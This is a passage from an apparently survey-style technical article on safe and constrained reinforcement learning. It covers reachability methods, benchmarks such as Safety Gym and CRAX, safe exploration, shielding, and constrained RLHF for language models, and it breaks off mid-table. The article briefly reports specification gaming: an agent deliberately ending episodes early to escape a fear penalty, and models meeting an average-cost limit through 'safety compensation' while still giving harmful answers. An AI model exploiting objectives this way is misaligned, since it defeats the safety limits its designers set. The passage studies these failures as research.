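where $T$ is the step at which the risk passes $\eta$. To estimate $T$, they assume that risk rises linearly over an unsafe episode. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, 100 steps and an initial risk of zero, the risk passes 0.9 after 90 steps and $\lambda$ must exceed 18.

Real risk often rises abruptly. For a car with a fixed driver and no random disturbances, the true probability of a crash is either 0 or 1 in every state. The classifier may also detect the danger late. If its estimate stays low until the last of the 100 steps, $\lambda$ must exceed 190, more than ten times the calculated value. The printed algorithm seems to make late detection more likely, because it stores only the final state-action pair before each violation as an unsafe example. Any earlier warning then depends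 on how the network generalises from those pairs.

Despite this, Zhang and Guo's agents earned high total reward with few falls during training on four simulated walking and running robots. In three runs per method, they far outperformed two Lagrangian methods. Compared with the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, which learns to predict the environment, they did slightly worse on Ant and Cheetah and better on Hopper and Humanoid. Three runs are too few to rank such similar results with confidence.

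### Learning fear from examples

Intrinsic fear and contrastive risk prediction both need failures to learn from. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent a small set of examples, much as a parent warns a child about a hot stove. The set contains 38 short image sequences that approach a danger and 38 that do not. A memory network compares the agent's last three views with these sequences, and the agent loses reward if the resemblance to danger exceeds a threshold.

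They tested this on Sidewalk, a task in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and some moves end the episode without any penalty. Episodes last at most 150 steps. Agents survived for an average of 115 steps without fear, 129 with a low threshold, 135 with a middle one and 108 with a high one. The average task reward was at most 0.001 in every case, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy. These agents almost never reached the goal, although the paper's summary claims an agent "able to solve environments" of this kind.

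An older fear penalty, which compared single images, did worse than no fear at all, and agents trained with it survived for only 61 steps. The penalty never fell to zero, so every extra step reduced the agent's total reward, and Sanchez and colleagues explain that its best plan was to end the episode early. The average loss was about 0.49 per step, so in two more steps the agent would lose more than it could gain by reaching the goal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues described the same deliberate failure, but here the fear penalty itself makes dying worthwhile.

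### The worst violation instead of the sum

All these methods add up penalties over time, so an agent that stays near the unsafe set keeps paying. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, looks only at the worst moment of a trajectory. Let $h(s)$ be positive if state $s$ violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. The safety value function is the worst violation that a policy will meet from $s$ onwards:

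$$V_h^\pi(s)=\max_{t\ge 0} h(s_t),\qquad V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi V_h^\pi(s).$$

If $V_h^\pi(s)\le 0$, the agent never violates the constraint. The feasible set therefore consists of the states where $V_h^*(s)\le 0$.

Suppose a stop line replaces the wall, and $h$ is the number of metres by which the car has passed it, with negative values before the line. From a distance $x$ and at a speed $v$ towards the line, full braking gives the lowest safety value,

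$$V_h^*(x,v)=\frac{v^2}{10}-x.$$

The car moving at 20 m/s, 30 metres from the line, has a value of 10 because it will overshoot by 10 metres. The parked car has a value of −5. Waiting there for an hour does not change this value, so constraining the value does not discourage the car from waiting safely near the line.

The worst violation is either the present one or the worst still to come, which gives a version of Bellman's equation:

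$$V_h^*(s)=\max\big\{h(s),\ \min_a V_h^*(s')\big\}.$$

Control engineers traditionally solve the continuous-time version of this equation on a grid of states. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points for the car's position and speed, but a trillion for a six-dimensional system. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of this approach at about six dimensions.

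### Discounting the worst violation

An agent can learn safety values from experience without a grid, but the equation above does not always determine them. If the parked car's best action is to stay where it is, its next state is the same as its present one. The equation then becomes $V=\max\{-5,V\}$, which every number from −5 upwards satisfies. A learning algorithm that starts with a value of 10 may never correct that value.

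Ganai and colleagues' survey describes the most common remedy, which Fisac and co-workers introduced in 2019. Their discounted safety Bellman equation is

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\big\{h(s),\ \min_a V(s')\big\}.$$

For the parked car, −5 is now the only solution. In general, each full update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to a single solution.

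With discounting, the value is no longer exactly the worst violation. Suppose $h$ is −5 for $k$ steps, then reaches 5 whatever the agent does. The true safety value is 5 throughout, but the discounted value at the start is $-5+10\gamma^k$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this is negative once $k$ reaches 69, so the function marks the starting state as safe even though a violation is unavoidable.

The survey avoids this error by setting $h$ to zero wherever the constraint holds, so that any violation that is certain to happen later leaves a positive value. But discounting shrinks a violation 500 steps away to less than 1 per cent of its original size, which a neural network can hardly distinguish from zero. Ganai and colleagues list the mismatch between the discounted and undiscounted problems as an unsolved difficulty of these methods.

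### Adding reward to reachability

A policy that always minimises the safety value is safe but does no useful work. The car would stay as far from the stop line as it could, or drive away from it. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) point out that the agent has to take the safest action only at the boundary of the feasible set and can pursue reward elsewhere.

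RCRL maximises the expected return from feasible starting states, subject to $V_h^\pi(s)\le 0$ at each of them. From other starting states, it ignores the return and minimises the worst violation. If the starting states include the whole feasible set, every policy that satisfies the constraint can keep the agent safe when it starts from any state in that set.

The agent does not know the feasible set in advance, so Yu and colleagues give each state its own Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(s)$, as Qin and colleagues do for density limits, and represent the multipliers by a network. Training solves

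$$\min_\pi\max_\lambda\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[-V^\pi(s)+\lambda(s)V_h^\pi(s)\big].$$

Where the car can stop with room to spare, $V_h^\pi$ is negative and the multiplier falls to zero. Where it cannot stop in time, the multiplier rises to a preset maximum, and reducing the overshoot dominates the objective. At the boundary, the multiplier settles between zero and the maximum.

Yu and colleagues prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy with probability one if the safety values change fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. The proof covers only finite sets of states and actions, so it does not apply to the continuous robot tasks in their experiments. The method also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

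They first tested RCRL on a problem much like the braking car. A point mass moves along a line with a maximum acceleration of 0.5, and its position and speed must stay between −5 and 5. At the centre with a speed of 3, the mass satisfies both limits, but it needs 9 units of distance to stop and has only 5. The feasible set that RCRL learned closely matched a numerical solution.

They also compared RCRL with control barrier functions, which restrict how fast an agent may approach a limit. The version they used for training requires the rate of change of $h$ to be at most $-\mu h$, where the designer chooses $\mu$. A badly chosen rule can be too strict at some distances and unsafe at others. With $\mu=0.5$ per second, for example, the car's speed in m/s may be at most half its distance to the line in metres. At 5 metres this allows only 2.5 m/s, although the brakes can stop the car from 7 m/s.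 At 100 metres it allows 50 m/s, from which the car needs 250 metres to stop.

In a simulated drone task, the target path was a circle that went above and below the permitted heights. Over five runs, RCRL learned to stay within the limits and otherwise followed the circle closely. The barrier method also avoided violations, but its drone only moved horizontally. Drones trained with a Lagrangian method or a fixed penalty earned more reward by flying outside the limits.

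RCRL also satisfied the constraints best on three *Safety Gym* tasks, where the robots received up to 112 sensor readings, and its returns were similar to or better than those of the barrier method. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that there are more violations early in training, because the policy explores the boundary of the feasible set before it has learned where it is.

### When the outcome is random

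Traditional reachability allows for disturbances by assuming the worst one within known bounds. If rain might reduce the car's braking to 3 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s must stay 67 metres from the line instead of 40 metres, even when the road is dry. If a disturbance has no bound, every state may be infeasible.

Averaging the recursion over random outcomes can underestimate the expected worst violation. Suppose $h$ is 1 now and the worst later violation is 0 or 4 with equal probability. The expected worst violation is $(1+4)/2=2.5$, but the recursion takes the larger of 1 and the average future value, 2, and so returns 2.

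Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this error by recording only whether a violation occurs. Their reachability estimation function $\phi^\pi(s)$ is the probability that the agent ever enters the unsafe set:

$$\phi^\pi(s)=\max\big\{\mathbf{1}[s\text{ is unsafe}],\ \mathbb{E}\,\phi^\pi(s')\big\}.$$

The probability of reaching the unsafe set is 1 if the agent is already in it. Otherwise, it is the average of the probabilities at the possible next states. A chance constraint limits this same probability.

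Their method, Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), also changes what the agent does after it has left the feasible set. If $h$ is 1 throughout the hazard zone, a robot that leaves after one step and a robot that stays for fifty have the same worst violation, so RCRL gives the robot no safety reason to leave. Outside the feasible set, RESPO minimises the expected discounted sum of costs, so leaving the hazard zone at once is best. Ganai and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments, the best policy under this objective returns to the feasible set whenever it can, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

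If $p$ is the estimated probability of a violation under the safest policy, RESPO weights the goal of earning reward within the constraint by $1-p$ and the goal of reducing cost by $p$. Relative to reward, cost has a weight of

$$\lambda+\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p=0.1$, the second term is only 0.11. With $p=0.99$, it is 99, and reducing cost largely determines the policy.

The constraint is less clear. It requires the expected cost from each starting state to be zero "with probability $1-\phi^*$", where $\phi^*$ is the safest policy's probability of a violation. But an expected cost is a single number, so the constraint sets a limit of zero, which no policy can meet if even the safest one sometimes fails. The designer also cannot choose an acceptable risk, such as one failure in a thousand episodes. RESPO is better understood as a way to balance reward against cost when some risk is unavoidable.

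RESPO balanced reward and safety well in simulation. On PointButton, a *Safety Gym* task with moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. On HalfCheetah, RESPO had no violations and the highest reward among the safety methods. When Ganai and colleagues replaced the expected cost with the worst violation but kept the probability estimate, total costs became very high. This supports their argument that the worst violation is a weak training signal, because improvements elsewhere in the episode don't change it.

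In another test, two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. RESPO kept them away from the walls at every step and usually, but not always, kept them the required distance apart.

### Exact functions and learned approximations

A safety value of zero or less rules out future violations only if the value is correct. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, 39.5 metres from the stop line. Its true safety value is 0.5, so it will overshoot by half a metre. A network that underestimates the value by 1 metre would put the car in the feasible set. The designer could require a value of at most −1 as a safety margin, but this works only if the error never exceeds 1 metre in any state the car can reach, which tests on sampled states cannot establish.

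Training for reward can make such errors more harmful. The most rewarding route often runs along the boundary of the feasible set, where a small error changes whether a state is judged safe. Training also tends to push the policy towards states whose danger the network has underestimated. Ganai and colleagues' survey adds that learned reachability methods need many samples and can suffer from catastrophic forgetting, the problem that intrinsic fear was meant to solve.

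*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), separates two causes of failure: a badly designed constraint and an imperfectly trained policy. They illustrate the first with a controller that plans only five steps ahead in an emergency-braking task. At 20 m/s and ten steps per second, five steps cover 10 metres, a quarter of the distance the car needs to stop, so the controller brakes too late.

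Yang and colleagues illustrate imperfect training with a car under a reachability constraint. After 50 training steps, the policy takes the car out of the region from which it can stay safe, and the car later violates the real limit. After 10,000 steps, the car stays inside the region throughout the example. In general, they expect the set of states from which a policy stays safe to start small and grow during training towards the best policy's set. They do not address how close a learning algorithm can come to that policy.

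For a braking car, a researcher can calculate the true feasible set on a grid and see which states the policy still gets wrong. That calculation is impossible for a robot with 112 sensor readings, so experiments on such robots measure how often the agent violated its constraint in the episodes the researchers ran, and do not show that the learned feasible set is correct.

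## Do agents stay within their limits, during training and after it?

Most comparisons of constrained methods report the finished policy's average cost over test episodes. This average leaves out violations during training and hides differences between episodes.

### What to measure

Suppose the cost limit in the hazard-zone example is 1. During the first half of training, the robot always enters the zone and leaves with probability 0.1 after each step. During the second half, it follows policy B, which is also its final policy.

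| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average cost of the final policy | 1 |
| Average cost per episode over the whole of training | 5.5 |
| Share of final episodes that cost more than 1 | 9% |
| Mean cost of the worst tenth of final episodes | 10 |

The robot meets the limit on the first measure only.

When Ray and colleagues released *Safety Gym* in 2019, they proposed measuring safety during training by the cost rate, which *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) defines as the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. An agent that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode has a cost rate of 0.025. An agent that incurs 50 per episode in the first half of training and nothing in the second has the same cost rate, although it spent half its training at twice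 the limit.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, avoid this by counting only the excess. If $\hat C(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ steps of training, $d$ the limit and $T$ the length of training, their cumulative violation is

$$\frac{1}{d\,T}\int_0^T \max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\ 0\big)\,dt.$$

The agent that is always at its limit scores 0, and the other agent scores 0.5.

Eckel and colleagues object that none of the usual measures distinguishes one long violation from several short ones. They give the example of two paths through a circular forbidden area that have similar total costs, although one spends eight steps in a row inside the area and the other at most three. For their own measure, they divide the longest run of violations in each episode by the episode's length, take the highest result in each batch of episodes, and average over batches.

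This measure can make algorithms with larger batches look worse even if their episodes are no more dangerous. In Eckel and colleagues' tests, two of the five algorithms collected at least ten episodes per batch and the other three collected one. If one episode in ten contains a long run of violations, a batch of ten will include at least one such episode about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a batch of one.

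### Safety Gym and its successors

*Safety Gym* gave researchers a common set of simulated navigation tasks. In a typical one, a robot drives to a goal among hazards, each step inside a hazard costs 1, and the cost limit is 25 per episode. Simple Lagrangian methods matched or beat Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) on the suite. Achiam helped to develop both CPO and Safety Gym. A 2023 successor, Safety-Gymnasium, added more robots, tasks and algorithms.

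Both suites run mainly on ordinary processors, which makes large comparisons slow. CRAX runs its simulations on a graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their evaluation, which took two weeks, would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. They compared seven safe methods and an unconstrained agent on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method ten times per task, for 500 million steps, with a cost limit of 25.

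The unconstrained agent used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The safe methods included FOCOPS (Zhang, Vuong and Ross's first-order method), P3O and CRPO. P3O raises a penalty on cost when the agent exceeds the limit. CRPO, which uses no penalty, improves the reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces the cost otherwise. The table gives the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was below 25. The last column counts the tasks, out of 24, on which the method also had the highest reward of any within the limit.

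| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Highest reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PID Lagrangian | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| P3O | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| CRPO | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sauté RL | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO without a constraint | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

PPO-Lagrangian, the simplest of the adaptive methods, stayed within its limit most reliably. However, the counts don't distinguish small excesses from large ones. The PID version exceeded the limit on five tasks, but its average cost was never above 26.5. Sauté RL reached a cost of 480 on a task where a humanoid robot must stay below a speed limit. Its settings may partly explain this, since Tomilin and colleagues used a penalty of only 1 for an exhausted budget. With a penalty of 20, Sauté RL met the limit on all three tasks they tried,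 but its reward was negative on each.

Meeting the cost limit does not always show that a safe method works. On the easiest version of a task where a humanoid must duck under a ceiling, even the unconstrained agent stayed below the limit of 25. In the hardest version of another task, a six-legged robot may touch the ground only with its middle feet. Five of the safe methods met the limit there with a reward of 0.1 or less, so they count as safe in the table although they had not learned to walk. The unconstrained agent had a reward of 15.6 and a cost of 136.

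The averages also hide differences between training runs. With an average of 24.9 over ten runs, some of the ten policies may still have exceeded the limit. The comparison does not measure the worst episodes either.

### How much reward does the limit cost?

On the easiest navigation task, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9, 6 per cent less reward than the unconstrained agent, which earned 36.6 at a cost of 100. On the hardest version, PPO-Lagrangian earned 7.0, 73 per cent less than the unconstrained agent's 25.7.

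Staying within the cost limit did not require this loss of reward. On the same hard task, P3O achieved a reward of 56.0 at a cost of 23.5. That reward was eight times PPO-Lagrangian's and more than twice the unconstrained agent's. The unconstrained agent could have followed P3O's policy but failed to find one as good, so its reward is a poor estimate of what an agent could achieve without the limit.

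The ranking of methods by reward can also depend on a setting unrelated to the constraint. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened PPO's restriction on policy changes from 0.3 to 0.1 on a task where the robot pushes a block, the rewards of both Lagrangian methods and of P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, with the cost still close to 25. That put them ahead of FOCOPS, which had led on this task.

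Results from only a few training runs are also uncertain. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on the easiest level of each task, then calculated how uncertain the results would have been with fewer runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 40 per cent either side of the average with three runs, and about 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to be so similar that the interval was narrower than with all 20. Many published comparisons of safe methods use three to five runs, so small differences in their results are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

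### Estimating cost from short samples

Fast simulators create a new difficulty for constrained training. They run thousands of copies of an environment at once, each for only a few steps between policy updates. The limit applies to the cost of a whole episode, but most updates use data from only parts of episodes.

Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, ran many copies of *Safety Gym*-style tasks in parallel. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and each copy ran for 10 steps between updates. If all copies start together, episodes end only once every 100 updates, and the agent has to rely on an old cost estimate in between. With 2,000 copies and a cost limit of 25, CPO's average cost was 55 for a simple point-shaped robot and 66 for a car.

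To fix this, they start groups of copies at different points in the episode, so that one group covers steps 1 to 10, the next covers steps 11 to 20, and so on. The sum of the groups' average costs estimates the cost of a full episode under the current policy. This reduced CPO's cost to 27 and 29, both still over the limit.

To get below it, Lim and Yoo subtract a safety margin from the limit. Let $E$ be the number of copies, $S^2$ the variance of their individual estimates, $R$ the highest value an estimate can take, and $\delta$ the accepted probability of error. The main part of the margin is

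$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{E}}+\frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(E-1)}.$$

Each copy samples 10 of the 1,000 steps, so its estimate is 100 times the cost it observed, and $R$ is 1,000 without discounting. At $\delta=0.05$, the second term is 4.3 with 2,000 copies and 1.1 with 8,000. The margin also has a smaller second part, which corrects for the influence of earlier policies on where each copy starts, but it had little effect in the tests.

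The table gives CPO's results for the point robot, averaged over eight training runs.

| Copies | Reward without margin | Cost without margin | Reward with margin | Cost with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.6 | 27.1 | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| 8,000 | 21.2 | 27.0 | 18.8 | 21.2 |
| 32,000 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 23.4 | 23.1 |

With few copies, the margin reduced the reward by nearly half. With 32,000 copies, it reduced the reward by about 2 per cent, because the agent could measure its own cost more precisely. At least in this task, much of the reduction came from uncertainty about the cost.

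Lim and Yoo prove that if the estimated cost plus the margin is within the limit, the true expected cost is too, with probability $1-\delta$. The theorem assumes that the second part of the margin is large enough. Its guarantee covers the policy that collected the data, not the new policy that the update produces. The probability also applies to each check separately, so at $\delta=0.05$ an agent that makes 500 updates could wrongly pass about 25 checks.

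### Violations on the way to a safe policy

An agent that finishes training within its cost limit may still have exceeded it while learning. On the easiest version of the humanoid speed task, PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version, P3O and FOCOPS all finished within the limit, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it during training. P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the limit itself. FOCOPS avoided violations largely because its robot barely learned to walk, earning a reward of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian.

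Tomilin and colleagues found that P3O learned fastest on average among these four methods, but also had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight tasks. The PID version exceeded the limit less than the ordinary Lagrangian method on every task where either exceeded it, as expected of a controller designed to prevent overshooting. On two navigation tasks, all four methods exceeded the limit noticeably, because the agent had to learn which actions were unsafe by taking them.

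If an agent has to learn on a physical robot, the designer needs some assurance about every policy it tries.

### Guarantees after training and during it

Wachi and colleagues record, for several dozen methods, whether the agent has been proved safe during training, after convergence, or both. They list no safety guarantee for CPO, the common Lagrangian methods, FOCOPS or P3O. Evidently they do not count CPO's bound on how far a policy may exceed its limit as a guarantee. For CRPO and Sauté RL, they list a guarantee after convergence only.

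A guarantee of this kind is a weak predictor of whether an agent will stay within its limit in practice. PPO-Lagrangian has no such guarantee but met its limit on 23 of the 24 CRAX tasks, while CRPO, which has one, met it on 14. The guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, for instance about how accurately the agent can estimate costs, and a neural network trained for a fixed number of steps may not satisfy them.

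Offline reinforcement learning counts as safe during training because the policy is trained on recorded data and the agent does not act until training is over. This moves the risk to the start of deployment, when the policy may reach situations that the recordings do not cover.

The remaining methods offer safety guarantees even while the agent acts and learns, but they have to assume some prior knowledge. Often the designer supplies a starting policy or a set of states known to be safe, and the agent explores outwards from there.

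To safely expand the set of states it knows are safe, the agent must judge actions it has not tried. Many methods assume that costs or dynamics change smoothly. Suppose a planetary rover measures a cost of 0.2 where it stands, the limit is 1, and the cost rises by at most 0.4 per metre. Every point within 2 metres must then be safe, and a measurement at one of those points may show that points farther away are safe too. The assumption fails at the edge of a cliff, where the cost jumps.

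Other methods assume a model. Wachi and colleagues mention an approach to chance constraints that requires known, linear dynamics. They also describe a 2012 algorithm by Moldovan and Abbeel that lets an agent explore only where it can be sure of returning to its safe starting state. This restriction would keep a rover from driving into a crater it cannot climb out of.

### Sampling-based safe reinforcement learning

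*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines a safe start, smoothness and an approximate model. The next state is $f^*(x,a)$ plus random noise, where $x$ is the current state and $a$ is the action. The agent does not know $f^*$, but it starts with an approximate model and a bound on that model's error. At least one policy must stay below the cost limit, by some margin, under every function the bound allows.

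The agent represents its uncertainty by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a prediction and an error range at every point. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a number of candidate functions from the Gaussian process. Each is a possible version of how the world works.
2. Find the policy with the highest predicted return whose expected cost is below the limit, minus a margin, under every candidate. Also require the policy to pass through states where the model is uncertain, so that the episode yields useful data.
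3. Run the policy for one episode and update the Gaussian process.
4. Trim each candidate to fit the new, narrower error range, and return to step 2.
5. When no safe policy would yield enough new information, drop the exploration requirement and keep the safe policy with the highest predicted return.

With enough candidates, at least one is probably within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true function everywhere. A policy that is safe under all candidates is safe under that one, and the margin covers the remaining difference. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the policy's expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. Unlike Lim and Yoo's guarantee, this one covers all episodes together, but it still limits only the expected cost.

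The required number of candidates can be enormous. If the state has $n$ dimensions and the error bound is $B$, the number $M$ must satisfy

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-n(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)},$$

where $\phi(\zeta)\ge 0$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. With $B=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, a two-dimensional state needs more than 24,000 candidates even if $\phi$ is zero, and a six-dimensional state needs more than a trillion. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer were enough in practice. An agent that uses fewer may well be safe, but the theorem no longer proves it.

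The algorithm also comes close to the best return after a finite number of episodes, but only among policies it can reach by small, safe changes. For example, a car that knows a safe route to the left of an obstacle may never discover a shorter one to the right, because every route in between hits the obstacle.

Vignola and colleagues trained agents in simulation to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five runs on each task. Their method stayed within the limit at every stage and came close to the best possible return. A version that checked safety only under the average prediction violated the limit on both tasks.

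### Shielding

A designer can also leave the learning algorithm unchanged and filter the agent's actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) proposed a shield that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that would break a safety rule. Wachi and colleagues connect shielding with rules in a formal language such as temporal logic, which can express "never enter this area" precisely enough for a computer to check. Take a car that can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s², makes ten decisions per second, and is travelling at 20 m/s, 42 metres from a wall. If it accelerates for one more step, it will be 39.98 metres away and need 42.03 metres to stop, so the shield makes it brake instead. This protects even an untrained agent, but only if the shield's model of the car is right. On a wet road, where braking takes longer, the shield would act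 too late. An agent that trains behind a shield may also come to depend on it, because the agent never experiences the consequences of the actions the shield blocks.

### From simulation to physical systems

Few of these results involve a physical machine, partly because training requires so much experience. A robot that acts 60 times per second would need 96 days without a break to complete the 500 million steps of one CRAX training run.

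An agent trained in simulation often finishes with little margin below its cost limit, because Lagrangian methods tend to use up the whole limit when violations earn reward. If the limit is 25, a policy with an average cost of 24.9 in the simulator will exceed it when the real floor is slightly more slippery. Tomilin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot under a speed limit in two simulators, CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. The average cost ended close to 25 in both, with similar reward, but the robot learned about twice as fast in CRAX and overshot the cost limit less during training. They trained a separate policy in each simulator, so the test does not measure how well a policy trained in one would keep to its limit in the other.

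Camera images make the problem harder. Most of the agents in CRAX receive exact measurements of their joints or of the distance to hazards. When Tomilin and colleagues gave them small images instead, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, even without a constraint. On the other three, rewards fell and the agents kept to their limits less reliably.

Vignola and colleagues tested their method on a physical remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. The agent first trained on recordings of real drives, then continued to learn on the car itself, choosing an action 60 times per second. Over three runs, it earned more reward than its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A version that relied on an average cost estimate had higher costs during training.

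This is encouraging evidence that an agent can keep learning on real hardware without breaking its limit. But the car used a group of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, so the safety theorem does not apply to it. The starting recordings came from the same car, and someone had to put it back at its starting position after each episode. Three successful runs under those conditions are weak evidence that a robot could learn safely among people.

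## How are constraints used in training language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This fits the same framework as controlling a robot. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is then added to the state. An episode ends when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a maximum length.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

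That penalty can enforce a constraint. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) raise the penalty's weight when the model has moved further than a set threshold and lower it otherwise, so the weight behaves much like a Lagrange multiplier. To constrain harm, researchers add a second learned model, the cost model, which scores how harmful an answer is. The reward and cost models usually score only the finished answer, so each episode has a single cost.

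### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe their method as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. They asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless, so an annotator giving a single ranking has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single ranking. They also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm.

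The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training fits the cost $C$ to the labels through

$$\Pr(y\text{ is harmful})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-C(x,y)}}.$$

A cost of 0 means a 50 per cent chance that the answer is harmful, a cost of 5 means 99.3 per cent, and a cost of −5 means 0.7 per cent.

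Ideally, Dai and colleagues would require a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. That is hard to train for, because it covers every response the model could possibly give, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains. They limit the average cost instead and train with the Lagrangian method. If $J_C$ is the average cost and $d$ the limit, the multiplier follows

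$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(J_C-d).$$

The logarithm keeps the multiplier positive but makes a small multiplier slow to grow. Each step changes $\lambda$ by roughly $\alpha\lambda^2(J_C-d)$, so $\lambda$ changes a hundred times more slowly at 0.1 than at 1. After a long run of safe answers, training may take a while to respond to new violations.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small model even for 2023, in three rounds. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training data. Annotators judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers harmful and 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Human raters also found the final model more helpful.

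Each round used new prompts and new annotations, so this improvement cannot be attributed to the constraint alone. A comparison with fixed penalties isolates the constraint's effect better. Dai and colleagues tried seven penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier.

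### Learned costs

A simulator can count a robot's collisions exactly, but a cost model only estimates harm. Dai and colleagues' cost model, which separates safe from unsafe answers at a score of zero, agreed with the annotators' safety labels 96 per cent of the time in the first round and about 85 per cent of the time in later rounds. It correctly identified the more harmful of two answers about three times in four.

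Other researchers still use these models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its algorithm with a limit on average cost, using a cost model that Dai's group released. This appears to be the 2023 paper's unified model, which was trained on all three rounds of data and classified 86 per cent of answers correctly.

A separate cost model also takes up memory. In Safe RLHF, the reward and cost models are each as large as the language model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* objects to this memory use and builds instead on direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

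### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

Suppose a model answers ten prompts, nine with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8. The average cost is −0.1, so the model meets a limit of zero despite one very harmful answer. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

The problem is worse for language models than for robots because costs can be negative, so even a limit of zero on the average cost does not forbid violations or restrict how often they occur. For example, 99 answers with a cost of 0.1 and one with a cost of −10 average just below zero, so a model can meet the limit when 99 per cent of its answers are on the harmful side of zero.

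The scale of the costs makes such trades especially bad. By the formula above, lowering an answer's cost from −5 to −10 reduces its probability of being harmful by less than one percentage point. Yet that reduction is enough to offset another answer with a cost of 5, which is almost certainly harmful.

Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were harmful. More training under the limit on average cost did not make it safer.

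### Penalising each harmful answer

Peng and colleagues address this with rectified policy optimisation (RePO), which replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging, so safe answers can no longer offset harmful ones. The ten answers above then have an average cost of 0.8 and fail.

Requiring this average to be zero amounts to an almost-sure constraint, which no policy can satisfy with any margin, so the usual duality theory does not apply. RePO therefore uses a penalty weight that rises whenever the model gives harmful answers and never falls. It trains the model on helpfulness alone when an answer is harmless, and on a weighted mix of helpfulness and cost when it is harmful. In practice the weight has a maximum, so a large enough reward can still outweigh a little harm.

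The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. A cost of zero or less counts as safe in the third column.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
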